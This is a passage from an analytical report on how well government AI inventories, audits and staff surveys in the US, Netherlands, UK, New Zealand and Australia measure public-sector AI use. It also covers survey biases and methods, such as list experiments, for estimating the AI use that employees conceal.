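In December 2023, GAO published a review of 23 large civilian agencies, including every cabinet department except Defense. GAO checked the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB for fiscal year 2022, along with their public versions, for blanks, duplicates and obvious errors, and asked officials to explain the problems. The instructions at the time required each entry to include at least a name, a contact, a summary, a life-cycle stage and whether the agency could release it publicly.

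Twenty agencies reported 1,241 use cases, of which only 228 were clearly in operation. Five agencies (Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, OPM and the Social Security Administration) had supplied all the required information, but they reported just 19 use cases in total. The other 15 agencies, whose inventories had gaps or errors, reported more than 98 percent of the entries.

GAO called the information from those five agencies comprehensive, meaning that they answered the questions about each use case they listed, not that they listed every use case. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI and the federal prisons, listed four. By 2025 its list was one of the five longest in the government.

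| Problem | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 entries had no life-cycle stage |
| Life-cycle stage not among the official choices | 9 | 151 entries |
| Research that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 entries |
| Duplicate names | 4 | Eight entries also had matching summaries |
| Items the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 entries at the State Department |

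The agencies gave mostly mundane explanations for the errors. VA had entered "FDA approved" as a life-cycle stage because, its officials said, the listed stages did not fit its systems and the form had no "other" option. The US Agency for International Development said its staff had included research by mistake. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into use. Other agencies had read the instructions differently. None of this suggests that agencies were hiding anything, and several of the errors made the total too high. Without the 277 research entries, the total would have been 964.

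NASA, one of the nine agencies that wrongly included research, had the longest list in 2022, with 390 use cases. That supports its claim that its use of AI did not really jump in 2025, when its list grew from 18 to 425.

GAO also counted 888 use cases as public and 353 as undisclosed. Many of the 353 were probably left unmarked rather than kept secret, because GAO counted a use case as public only if the agency had explicitly marked it as releasable. If the agency left that question blank, GAO counted the use case as undisclosed. It counted all 117 of the Energy Department's use cases as undisclosed, although Lawrence and colleagues had found an Energy inventory with 45 use cases online in 2022. They also found 65 use cases in the Interior Department's inventory, the same number that Interior sent to OMB, but GAO counted only 43 of them as public.

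Overall, 72 percent of use cases were public, largely because NASA and the Commerce Department marked nearly all of theirs as releasable. Among the other agencies, the share was 44 percent.

Agencies were slow to fix their inventories. DHS sent GAO its 2023 inventory in March 2024 as evidence that it had acted on the audit, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### An agency that wrongly reported no AI

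Three of the 23 agencies, HUD, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Small Business Administration (SBA), told GAO that they had no AI use cases. The 2023 review tested the entries agencies had filed, so there was little to test at these three. The NRC did not have to file an inventory at the time. HUD's answer conflicted with the 2020 count, which had found AI there, and the SBA's answer turned out to be wrong.

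An agency can report in good faith that it uses no AI and be wrong because it didn't check all its offices. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* corrected one such report, by the SBA, in May 2026. The SBA had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. Officials said they had missed it because they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer, which runs the agency's technology.

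In 2024, the SBA introduced a form for collecting AI use cases from all its offices and compiled an internal list of 21. The agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but it did not publish one that year. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the employees responsible had left.

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI use cases for a review. Its first public inventory came a year later and listed seven use cases, all begun in June 2025 or later, so it apparently included none of the 21. OMB's rules also cover use cases discontinued within the past year, so at least some of the 21 may have belonged in the inventory. A reader relying on the public record alone would probably conclude that the SBA had just started using AI.

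In September 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) inspector general found that the agency's records omitted a Palantir pilot meant to find fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed and may have had good reasons, but FedScoop reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact use cases and that its AI governance board had not met.

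The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. One was to create and follow a process for collecting use cases from the whole agency, which the 2024 form was supposed to do.

### From 126 use cases to 25 at the IRS

The IRS audit gives the most detailed view of how an internal inventory shrinks before the public sees it. Besides comparing the 107 internal use cases with the 49 public ones in 2024, GAO followed those that were in the internal inventory in June 2025:

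| Group | Use cases |
|---|---|
| Active use cases in the IRS's internal inventory, June 2025 | 126 |
| Those not marked as sensitive or as exempt research | 61 |
| Those of the 61 that were in the Treasury's list of individual use cases, January 2026 | 25 |

The rules allow the IRS to withhold the 65 use cases behind the drop from 126 to 61, provided it labeled them correctly. It had marked 46 as sensitive, 10 as exempt research and nine as both. A use case can be sensitive if disclosing it would reveal how the agency enforces tax law. For example, publishing the signals that trigger an audit would help people avoid one.

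The drop from 61 to 25 is harder to justify. IRS officials told GAO that the agency had withheld some of the 36 missing use cases because the people responsible for them asked it to, and that the Treasury had withheld others. Neither is in itself a legal reason to omit a use case. Some of the 36 may have been left out for a better reason. For example, the IRS could have reported common commercial tools on OMB's separate form instead. Retirement is a weaker explanation, since recently retired use cases also belong in the inventory. GAO generally did not assess the January inventory, so it is unclear how many of the 36 should have been in it.

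The public list therefore included only 20 percent of the use cases that the IRS had recorded seven months earlier. The Treasury may also have listed newer IRS use cases, so the agency's public total may be higher than 25. GAO published its own list of the IRS's non-sensitive use cases with the audit, and that list probably includes many that the Treasury left out.

### Late and mislabeled entries

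Withholding affects only what the public sees. Late entries, wrong entries and omissions also affect what the agency's own managers know.

The IRS often added AI use cases to its internal inventory late. Besides the 43 that began before August 2022 but were not added until 2023 or later, GAO found 27 that were added several months after work on them began and 11 that took at least a year or two. Officials blamed changing rules and the time it took to tell everyone about the inventory.

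The late entries give a rough idea of how incomplete the first list was. In August 2022 the IRS reported 10 use cases. If none of the 43 late entries was among them, at least 53 existed at the time, and the list covered at most 19 percent. Coverage could have been lower, because this count leaves out any use case that the IRS ended before listing it or still hasn't found. Some of the missing use cases may have been exempt in 2022, so the IRS did not necessarily break the rules by omitting them.

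Even when a use case is on the list, its entry may be wrong or incomplete. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. Nearly 10 percent of entries did not give the use case's status or life-cycle stage, and at least 10 percent did not name all the business units involved.

One entry covered a model the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units had since begun using it to select returns they suspected of breaking the rules. GAO counted these as three use cases, while the IRS counted them as one because they had a similar goal. Both ways of counting are defensible, but GAO has the better argument for oversight purposes, because the units deal with different groups of taxpayers and a model suitable for research may not be suitable for enforcement.

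Errors like these can affect oversight as well as statistics. In fall 2024 the IRS was using deployment dates from the inventory to decide which use cases to review first, so that it could meet an OMB deadline. GAO noticed that some of the dates were wrong, and the IRS corrected them in time.

The team that runs the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025. It stopped its quality reviews and accepted entries that had only a name, contacts and a business unit. Officials told GAO they would rather have a partial entry than none. That seems sensible, because a blank field is much easier to notice than a missing system. It also means that an agency can list more of its systems while recording less about each one.

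### Systems missing from the internal inventory

In June 2025, GAO reported that the internal inventory was missing AI used by ID.me, a company the IRS pays to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The agency then began adding entries for two ID.me use cases.

The Criminal Investigation unit knew about the tools it left out, which came from contractors and gather online information for criminal cases. Officials said they found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear about commercial tools and worried that listing them would reveal sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven use cases after OMB published clearer instructions for 2025.

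The first reason is plausible. Under IRS policy, all AI belonged in the internal inventory, but neither the policy nor the agency's requests for entries specifically mentioned contractors' AI or law enforcement. The second reason might justify keeping a tool off the public list, but not off the internal one. GAO suggested that the internal inventory could contain a brief description, with the details in a separate, restricted list.

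If the IRS withholds a tool from the public, its own AI staff can still check whether the tool is high-impact and has the required safeguards, but if the tool is missing from the internal inventory, they may not know to check it. This is the main practical difference between withholding a system and omitting it.

The IRS revised its policy in February 2026 to cover contractors' AI and sensitive uses more explicitly. It also agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to find every existing contract that involves AI.

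### Why known omissions do not give an omission rate

The IRS left at least nine known use cases out of its inventory, two involving ID.me and seven from Criminal Investigation. Adding these to the 126 listed gives a total of 135, of which the nine are 7 percent, but the true share missing may be different because there may be other omissions that haven't been found.

GAO found the nine missing systems by following leads from documents and its related audits, and by interviewing officials responsible for systems that might be missing. This kind of search can prove that an inventory is incomplete and give a minimum number of missing systems. It can't show what share of all systems is missing, because nobody knows how many there are in the places GAO didn't search.

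Suppose an auditor has suspicions about three of an agency's 30 offices and finds two unlisted systems in each. The agency's list is missing six systems if the other 27 offices reported everything, and 60 if they also left out two each. The true number is probably well below 60, since the auditor picked the offices that looked worst, but the findings don't show how far below. The auditor could have estimated the total by checking a random sample of offices.

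The IRS has reason to expect more omissions from its list. About 80 percent of its listed use cases involved contractors in some way, but as of May 2025 it had not searched its existing contracts for AI. A procurement official said the agency still had thousands of contracting documents to examine. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the agency added 10 use cases from contracts it already had.

Procurement officials warned that keyword searches could miss some AI, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. An official who had tested such searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS had software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, which it had listed in its AI inventory. As of May 2025, the IRS had no plans to use the software to look for other AI.

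### How much Dutch government AI was in the public register

*Focus on AI in central government* (2024), an English summary of an investigation by the Netherlands Court of Audit, reports that 70 government organizations were using or had used 433 AI systems. Only 5 percent of these systems were in the country's public Algorithm Register.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 5 percent of the AI in use was public. The full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) (the court's Dutch name and title), shows what the 433 systems were:

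| Status | Systems |
|---|---|
| Experiment under way | 167 |
| Ended | 141 |
| In use | 120 |
| Unknown | 5 |

The register contained 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 percent. The court does not report how many of those 22 were in use, so the register could have covered from none to 18 percent of the 120 systems in use. The 5 percent figure therefore can't be compared directly with the IRS's 20 percent, which is based only on active use cases.

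Organizations could leave a system out of the register without breaking a rule, because Dutch policy gave them until the end of 2025 to register AI with a significant impact and did not require them to register every system. The court does not say how many of the 30 current systems and experiments that organizations rated as high-risk were in the register, which would have been a better test.

The summary also reports that 88 percent of organizations use no more than three AI systems, but this includes the 29 that use none. Among the 40 that do use AI, the share is 80 percent.

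The court chose the 70 organizations for their effect on citizens and businesses, and all of them answered. (Three ministries answered together, so the results treat the 70 as 69.) When an organization left fields blank, the court contacted it. This largely solved the problem of missing replies, but it could not reveal systems that organizations had failed to report, because the court relied on their own accounts and did not check whether these were correct or complete. One organization told the court there was a real chance of acquiring AI from a supplier without knowing it, as had happened at the IRS with ID.me.

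The risk labels were not very consistent either. Three organizations reported AI for comparing fingerprints. One rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. They may have been using it for different purposes, which can change the rating under the EU's AI Act. But the Netherlands Court of Audit pointed out that organizations have an incentive to choose a low rating, because high-risk systems must meet stricter requirements.

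The register has grown since the audit, from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible for it (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The total does not show how many of the 433 systems have since been added, and it includes algorithms that are not AI and entries from local governments, which the court did not survey. The minister decided not to make registration a legal duty for now, but asked the central government's internal auditors to test whether the register was complete.

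## Surveys of agencies and public employees

Federal inventories don't record how many officials use AI or how often, so most figures on staff use come from surveys. Since 2024, pollsters and companies have put AI use in the public sector at 25 percent, 43 percent, 70 percent and "nearly 90 percent". AI use grew during those years, but much of the disagreement comes from who answered and what they were asked.

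In some surveys, one official answers for a whole agency, while in others employees answer for themselves. Both kinds can be accurate and still give very different percentages for AI use in the same government.

### One official answering for an agency

New Zealand's Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads on AI for the country's public service, has surveyed agencies every year since 2023. In the first round, the office sent a questionnaire to 99 organizations and encouraged them to share it, according to its *Full results*. Respondents rated how mature their agency's AI use was, and 35 percent chose "none". Several people from one organization may therefore have answered, so dividing the number of responses by 99 would not give a response rate.

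In 2024 the office asked agencies for use cases instead. That year's *Full results* lists 108 use cases from 37 of the 50 agencies surveyed. The other 13 either had no AI or did not answer, and the office's summary does not separate the two groups, so the share of agencies with AI was between 74 and 100 percent. This range is not comparable with the 65 percent of respondents who reported some AI use in 2023, because that figure counts people rather than agencies and comes from a different question.

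In 2025 the office invited a wider range of organizations, and 70 of them reported 272 use cases, according to its *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. The office took the larger number as evidence that AI uptake is increasing. But 26 of the 70 were in the wider public sector, outside the core public service. If all 37 agencies from 2024 were core agencies, the trend looks like this with and without the 26:

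| | 2024 | 2025, all | 2025, core public service only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting AI | 37 | 70 | 44 |
| Use cases | 108 | 272 | 207 |
| Average per reporting agency | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Growth in use cases | | 152% | 92% |
| Growth in the average | | 33% | 61% |

Inviting more organizations made the total grow faster, but it made the average grow more slowly because the 26 added organizations listed only 2.5 use cases each. Someone could therefore quote the total to show rapid growth or the average to play it down.

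Even the 92 percent increase may overstate growth in AI use, because seven more core agencies reported AI in 2025 than in 2024, and some of them may have had it before they reported it.

The number of use cases in operation rose from 15 to 55, but the office does not say how many of the 55 came from the wider public sector. If those organizations had put the same share of their use cases into operation as the core agencies, they would account for about 13, and the core agencies would have gone from 15 to about 42. The summary also does not give the number of organizations invited in 2025, so readers cannot calculate the response rate or the share of agencies that use AI.

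The UK's National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 89 government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), and 87 of them (98 percent) answered. The 89 included most ministries and the larger arm's-length bodies, which are public organizations that operate at some distance from ministers. The NAO asked each body to choose someone with the authority to answer for it, and suggested the chief digital and information officer.

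Respondents described their organization's "deployment of AI" by choosing from options that ranged from at least one fully deployed use case to no plans at all. Of the 87 bodies that answered, 32, or 37 percent, had deployed AI. Nonresponse hardly matters here, because the share among all 89 bodies would be between 36 and 38 percent however the other two had answered.

The definition of AI use matters much more. The NAO counted only machine learning, and it excluded AI included by default in existing tools, such as email filters, and employees' own ad hoc use of public chatbots. A ministry with no AI system of its own would have correctly answered that it had not deployed AI, even if 500 of its employees drafted letters with ChatGPT.

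Respondents may also not have known about every AI system in their organization. Only 15 of the 32 bodies with deployed AI told the National Audit Office (NAO) that they always or usually identified use cases at an organizational level before deployment. In the other 17, a system could well have gone into use without the digital chief knowing. The NAO did not verify the answers, and it warned against applying the results to the smaller bodies it had left out.

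Government bodies answered the survey in confidence, the National Audit Office (2024) explained in reply to a request for information about it. Confidentiality probably made them more candid about systems they would not want reported in the press, but it also means outsiders can't compare a body's answers with its public records.

IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* reports a far higher figure for Australia, where 87 percent of government agencies used AI in late 2025, based on 175 responses to a National Archives of Australia survey. This does not show that Australia is ahead of the UK, because the Australian survey came two years later, by which time office software with built-in assistants had become common, and it included agencies with ten or fewer staff. Only 15 percent of the agencies used AI to manage information, the archives' area of interest.

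### Adding plans to actual use

In January 2026, Google Public Sector, which sells Google's products to governments, published a poll of 250 federal IT "leaders and influencers". It had commissioned the poll from Government Executive, a media company that covers the federal government. According to the title of the announcement (Kelly, 2026), nearly 90% of federal agencies are "already using AI", but according to the text, nearly 90% of respondents "are planning to or are already using AI".

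The title changes the finding in two ways. It treats respondents as if each were an agency, although a large department may have supplied dozens of the 250 respondents and a small commission none, and it counts plans to use AI as use. Jamison (2026), in *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies*, kept closer to the survey question, writing that respondents' agencies have adopted AI or intend to.

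Readers can't tell from the combined figure how many respondents work at agencies that use AI now. Jamison reports that 54 percent use AI to process documents and data, so the share with some current use should be at least that high. It can't be much above 90 percent, but any value in between fits the published results.

The NAO found that 37 percent of UK bodies had deployed AI and another 37 percent had only pilots or plans. If it had combined the two groups as Google did, it could have reported that 74 percent were using or planning to use AI, twice the share with a system in operation. Plans are also an unreliable basis for forecasts, as the US inventory's pre-deployment entries showed.

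In the same Google poll, only 12 percent of civilian respondents and 2 percent of defense respondents reported completed adoption. Government Executive's *Workforce shortages, security fears among biggest hindrances to agency AI adoption* (2026) reports these figures but describes them as shares of agencies. Because the technology changes every few months, completed adoption is probably too strict a measure, while the measure behind the 90 percent figure is too loose.

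Kelly's announcement does not give the number of people invited, the response rate or the recruitment method. It also promotes Google's discounted AI package for the government as a solution to the budget problems respondents reported. The answers may still be accurate, but the poll can't show what share of federal agencies use AI.

This kind of research often confuses people with agencies. GovExec's *Scaling AI’s Impact in State and Local Government* describes a survey of 300 government employees and reports that 94 percent of "agencies" expect to use AI more in the next one to two years. Route Fifty's *AI is accelerating a new era of public sector innovation*, which may describe the same survey, reports that 94 percent of agencies "plan to adopt AI". An agency that already uses AI and expects to use more fits the first description but not the second.

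Reports of surveys can also overstate AI use. Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* (2025) says that 82 percent of employees in state chief information officers' (CIOs') organizations use generative AI, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The figure comes from a survey of CIOs by their association, NASCIO, so it may instead be the share of CIOs who said that their employees use generative AI. A CIO could say so even if only three of an office's 200 employees used it.

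### One user can make an agency an adopter

Suppose a government has ten agencies with 500 employees each, and five people in each agency use AI. All ten agencies can truthfully say that they use AI, so agency adoption is 100 percent, although only 1 percent of employees use it. If the number of users in each agency rises to 250, half of all employees use AI, but agency adoption is still 100 percent.

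Household surveys have the same problem. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, based on a Census Bureau survey from June 2025. But respondents reported whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, so a couple whose teenage son used a chatbot for homework would count as two adult users.

In business surveys, though, the share of organizations is lower than the share of workers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of US firms used AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, while 55 percent of workers in another Census Bureau survey had used it on the job. One reason is that most firms are small and most AI is in large ones. A separate Brookings article on AI use cites a study of 2018 data in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used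 AI, but those firms employed 18 percent of workers. (That does not mean 18 percent of workers used AI, only that they worked somewhere that did.)

Employees also use AI that their organization has not adopted, or that the person answering surveys for it doesn't know about. In the second quarter of 2026, 52 percent of US workers told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs, but only 47 percent said their organization had adopted it, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). At least 5 percent of workers therefore used AI at an organization that, as far as they knew, had not adopted it. The real share is probably higher, because that minimum assumes everyone at an adopting organization used AI, and some don't.

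An agency survey can therefore overstate or understate how much staff use AI. It counts an agency as an adopter even if only a handful of employees use AI, and it misses employees who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

### What employees report about themselves

The best recent figures on US public employees come from Gallup's quarterly workforce survey. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 17 percent in the second quarter of 2023 and 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, 21 percent of all public employees used AI daily or several times a week.

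Gallup draws its respondents from a standing panel that it recruits by random sampling. For the last quarter of 2025, it surveyed 22,368 employed adults between October 30 and November 13 (O’Brien and Sanders, 2026). The question was "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", and the seven possible answers ran from "daily" to "never". eMarketer's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces the question from an earlier round.

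Random recruitment is an advantage over a survey that anyone can join, but some self-selection remains because people can decline to join the panel and members can ignore a questionnaire. Gallup weights the results to match the population by gender, age, race, ethnicity, education and region, but this does not guarantee the right mix of teachers, police officers and office staff within the public sector. Makridis does not report the response rate or how many public employees answered.

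The sector figures also do not fit Gallup's overall figure. Makridis puts AI use at 43 percent in the public sector and 41 percent in the private sector, so the combined figure should fall between the two. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* gives Gallup's figure for all employees that quarter as 46 percent. A third group, such as people who did not name a sector, could raise the average. If that group were a tenth of employees, though, nearly 90 percent of them would have to use AI, which is implausible. Gallup more likely calculated the sector figures on a different base. The rise from 17 to 43 percent is far too large for this to explain, but the government's two-point lead over business is unreliable.

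An earlier academic survey, presented in *AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Giesecke, October 2024), found lower use. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, reported that a quarter of civil servants used generative AI for work and one in six used it at least weekly. The survey covered more than 1,000 people in twelve states, including employees of school districts, universities and special districts (local bodies that run a single service such as water supply).

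Generative AI use varied widely by occupation. In higher education, 71 percent of staff and 60 percent of faculty used it, compared with between zero and 13 percent among groups such as social workers, corrections officers and police. The overall average therefore depends on the mix of occupations among respondents. Suppose that 71 percent of university staff use AI and 15 percent of everyone else does. The average would be 26 percent if university staff were a fifth of respondents, but 21 percent if they were a tenth.

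The Hoover announcement does not include a response rate. The invitation, Stanford University's *Explores AI adoption in the public sector across the United States*, shows that the survey is about AI, so employees with no interest in AI had an easy reason to skip it. It also seems odd that more than 70 percent of the workers surveyed reported formal training in generative AI, yet 51 percent did not know whether their organization had a policy on it. Either the sample was unusual or the training figure covers only some of the respondents.

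Hoover concluded that government was behind the private sector by comparing its 25 percent with the two-thirds found in surveys of private-sector workers by McKinsey, and by Microsoft and LinkedIn. Gallup, which asked workers in both sectors the same question, found only 41 percent of private-sector employees using AI at the end of 2025, more than a year later. Most of the gap Hoover reported probably comes from comparing different surveys.

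The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey of March 2026 gives the 55 percent figure for workers. It can't fill the gap for government because, as Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* points out, the results cover US workers in general. They are useful mainly for showing how a percentage can depend on the question asked.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), respondents saw a definition of AI, with examples such as voice recognition and virtual agents, and then answered for each of 11 work tasks. Anyone who had used AI for at least one of them counted toward the 55 percent. But 30 percent of those users had not used AI at all in the previous week, and only 24 percent had used it every day. The same respondents therefore give three quite different results:

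| Measure of AI use at work | Share of all workers |
|---|---|
| Used AI for at least one of the 11 tasks | 55% |
| Used AI in the past week | 39% |
| Used AI every day in the past week | 13% |

The last figure is reassuring because it matches Gallup's finding that 13 percent of employees used AI daily in February 2026, even though the two surveys had different samples and questions. People probably know whether they use something every day, but whether they report ever having used it depends on how hard they think and what they remember while reading the questions. The bureau's article does not give a response rate for the March survey.

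### Sponsors, panels and wording

Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, tend to report higher use. In June 2024 the consulting firm EY (2024) collected 445 online responses and reported that about half of "public sector employees" used AI nearly every day. In the same quarter, Gallup found that 28 percent of public employees used AI, including those who used it only a few times a year.

EY surveyed senior professionals and leaders, and Hoover found that senior employees had adopted AI at the highest rate, so EY could get this result without distorting anything. The misleading step was describing this sample as public-sector employees in general.

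A vendor's choice of wording can have a similar effect. Appian, a business software company, surveyed 500 Australian public-sector workers, and Lagonsin (2026), in *AI use surges in Australian public sector amid data siloes*, reports that 70 percent "now use AI as part of their daily tasks". This could mean that they use AI every day, but it could equally mean that they only sometimes use it for ordinary work.

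Young (2025) avoided that ambiguity in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce*, a survey of 2,000 US state and local employees conducted by the MissionSquare Research Institute. According to the institute's summary, 46 percent used AI tools in their work but only 17 percent used them daily. The 46 percent is close to Gallup's figure for public employees later that year.

Some surveys choose respondents in ways that largely exclude nonusers. *AI impact at scale*, from ICF, another consulting firm, draws on 200 federal civilian employees "directly involved" in AI strategy, purchasing or implementation. Their complaints about red tape may be useful, but such a sample is unsuitable for estimating how common AI is. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, similarly surveyed members of its own network of federal executives, with funding from Microsoft. It sensibly reported their concerns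 and hopes instead of an adoption rate.

A very large sample can be just as selective. InnovateUS, which trains public employees, asks people about their experience with AI before they start a course. In more than 106,000 responses, 51 percent said they had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). With that many responses, chance would move the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points. The bias from who signs up could be many times larger, and its direction is unclear. The figure would be too high if experienced users skip a course for beginners, and too low if employees who don't care about AI never enroll.

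Respondents also use their own definitions of AI. Trendall (2025), in *'Generative AI is not the solution to every problem'*, reports on research with 150 UK officials from more than 20 departments, many of whom associated AI only with generative tools. Similarly, Brookings cites a survey of the public in which only 36 percent of respondents realized that products such as navigation apps and voice assistants use AI. A tax examiner who works through a list of suspicious returns may sincerely believe that she never uses AI, even though a model selected every return on the list. Staff surveys therefore mostly measure chatbot use and are a poor way to find the systems that affect the public most.

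The main estimates are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2023 | 87 of 89 UK public bodies | At least one fully deployed use case | 37% |
| Government Chief Digital Officer, 2024 | New Zealand agencies, 50 surveyed | At least one use case, including plans | 74% or more |
| IDM, 2025 | 175 Australian agencies | Agency uses AI | 87% |
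| Kelly, 2026 | 250 US federal IT leaders and influencers | Using AI or planning to | Nearly 90% |
| Hoover Institution, 2024 | Over 1,000 US public employees in 12 states | Uses generative AI for work | 25% |
| EY, 2024 | 445 senior US public-sector staff | Uses AI nearly every day | About 50% |
| Young, 2025 | 2,000 US state and local employees | Currently uses AI at work | 46% |
| Makridis, late 2025 | US public employees in Gallup's panel | Uses AI at least a few times a year | 43% |
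| Makridis, late 2025 | The same employees | Uses AI at least a few times a week | 21% |
| Lagonsin, 2026 | 500 Australian public employees | Uses AI "as part of daily tasks" | 70% |
| Blake, 2026 | 106,000 people starting a course | Has ever used generative AI | 49% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, 2026 | US workers in all sectors | Has used AI for any of 11 tasks | 55% |

The two broad US surveys of public employees from 2025, by Gallup and MissionSquare, agree fairly well. Somewhat under half of public employees used AI at work that year, and perhaps a fifth used it often. Both shares are probably higher now, because Gallup's figure for all US workers rose from 46 to 52 percent between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

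A government could get more complete data by surveying its own employees. The Australian Public Service Commission (2026) invited 187,816 employees from 113 agencies to take its yearly staff census, and 149,668 (80 percent) responded. If such a survey included a question on AI and every respondent answered it, the 20 percent who did not respond could change the result by at most 20 percentage points. The US federal staff survey would leave much more room for error because its response rate is much lower.

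### Employees who hide their AI use

So far the problem has been who answers and what they understand by the question. Some people also use AI and don't admit it.

Employees may have good reasons to hide their use of AI. According to Blake, 19 percent of the InnovateUS respondents who had never used generative AI were unsure whether they were allowed to use it at work. An employee who had used it but was equally unsure might well prefer to answer "never", especially in a survey from the employer. Others fear for their reputation or their job. The software company Ivanti surveyed more than 6,000 office workers, and 32 percent of those who used generative AI at work kept it secret from their employer, DIGIT reported. Thirty percent of users worried that their job might be cut.

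These workers did disclose their AI use to Ivanti, however. Keeping AI use from a manager is different from hiding it in an anonymous questionnaire, so the 32 percent doesn't estimate how many users a survey misses, but it suggests that workers will answer an outside pollster more frankly than their own department. Ivanti sells software for managing and securing workplace technology, so it has some interest in the idea that employers don't know what their staff are doing.

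In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas tried to measure how much people conceal their AI use. They asked 338 university students about their own use and then about their peers' use. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students put the share among their peers at about 90 percent. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas said students typically thought others used AI four or five days a week, but most commonly answered zero to one day for themselves.

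This is *indirect questioning*. The idea is that people feel freer to be honest about others, and that what they say about others partly reflects their own behavior. The researchers concluded from the students' explanations that the main cause of the gap was social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

But as KQED noted, students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. People notice the classmate who pastes everything into a chatbot more than the one who writes their own essay. Both explanations may be partly right, and the two percentages alone can't separate them. If nobody falsely claims to use AI, the 60 percent is a minimum for the students who answered. The 90 percent is an opinion about other people, so it would be wrong to treat it as the corrected figure.

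Being watched can also change how people use AI, as well as what they report. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment on an online labor marketplace, where workers were competing for contract extensions. They relied less on AI when a human resources evaluator could see that reliance, apparently because they feared looking unsure of their own judgment. A department that announces it will monitor AI use might therefore reduce it.

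None of these studies focused on government employees, and employees in some agencies could overstate their AI use instead. Federal policy now pushes agencies to adopt AI faster, and an official whose boss has just praised a new AI assistant may report using it weekly after opening it once.

### Better ways to ask a sensitive question

A *list experiment* gives people more privacy than a question about their peers, and it produces an estimate of their own behavior. It works in four steps:

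1. The researchers split respondents into two groups at random.
2. The first group sees a list of harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week" and "I attended a training course this year". Each person reports only how many are true.
3. The second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I used a chatbot for work without approval".
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second group's.

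If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, an estimated 35 percent of employees used a chatbot without approval. An employee who answers "three" does not reveal whether they did, because the answer could refer to any three statements.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which adapts the method to AI models, explains that the subtraction works only if people report their totals truthfully and adding the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the harmless ones. The harmless statements also need to be chosen carefully. If all of them are true for someone who used the chatbot, the highest possible total reveals that use, so the person may report a lower one.

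In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used a list experiment to estimate the share of Vietnamese undergraduates who had cheated with AI. The estimate was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly, which shows that direct questions can miss most of a behavior when people are ashamed of it. Officials probably hide ordinary AI use less than students hide cheating, so this ratio should not be used to adjust Gallup's 43 percent.

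*Randomized response* is an older method that uses chance to protect each person. In a common version, each respondent privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Half of the respondents should then say "yes" because of the coin. If the true share of users is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

share saying yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*

If 68 percent say "yes", *p* is 36 percent. The method fails if people don't follow the instructions, and some will refuse to say "yes" to something they have not done.

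Both methods add random noise to protect respondents, so they need far more people than a direct question to reach the same precision. With 2,000 respondents and a true share of 35 percent, a direct question has a margin of error of about 2 points. A list experiment with 1,000 people in each of its two groups has a margin of about 9 points if the number of items people report has a standard deviation of one. The list experiment would need roughly 35,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

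A list experiment needs more respondents than any of the polls of public employees had, apart from the InnovateUS responses. A staff-wide government survey would easily have enough. Australia's staff census, with nearly 150,000 respondents, could ask one random group directly about AI use and give the experiment's two lists to other random groups. The difference between the direct and list-based results would show how much AI use employees hide.

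## Evidence that does not depend on an agency's answer

Whether or not an agency answers a questionnaire, its use of AI leaves traces such as contracts, license lists, usage logs, privacy notices and the prose of government documents. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) compare these traces to the share prices from which the economist Armen Alchian worked out in 1954 that lithium was the fuel in the new hydrogen bomb.

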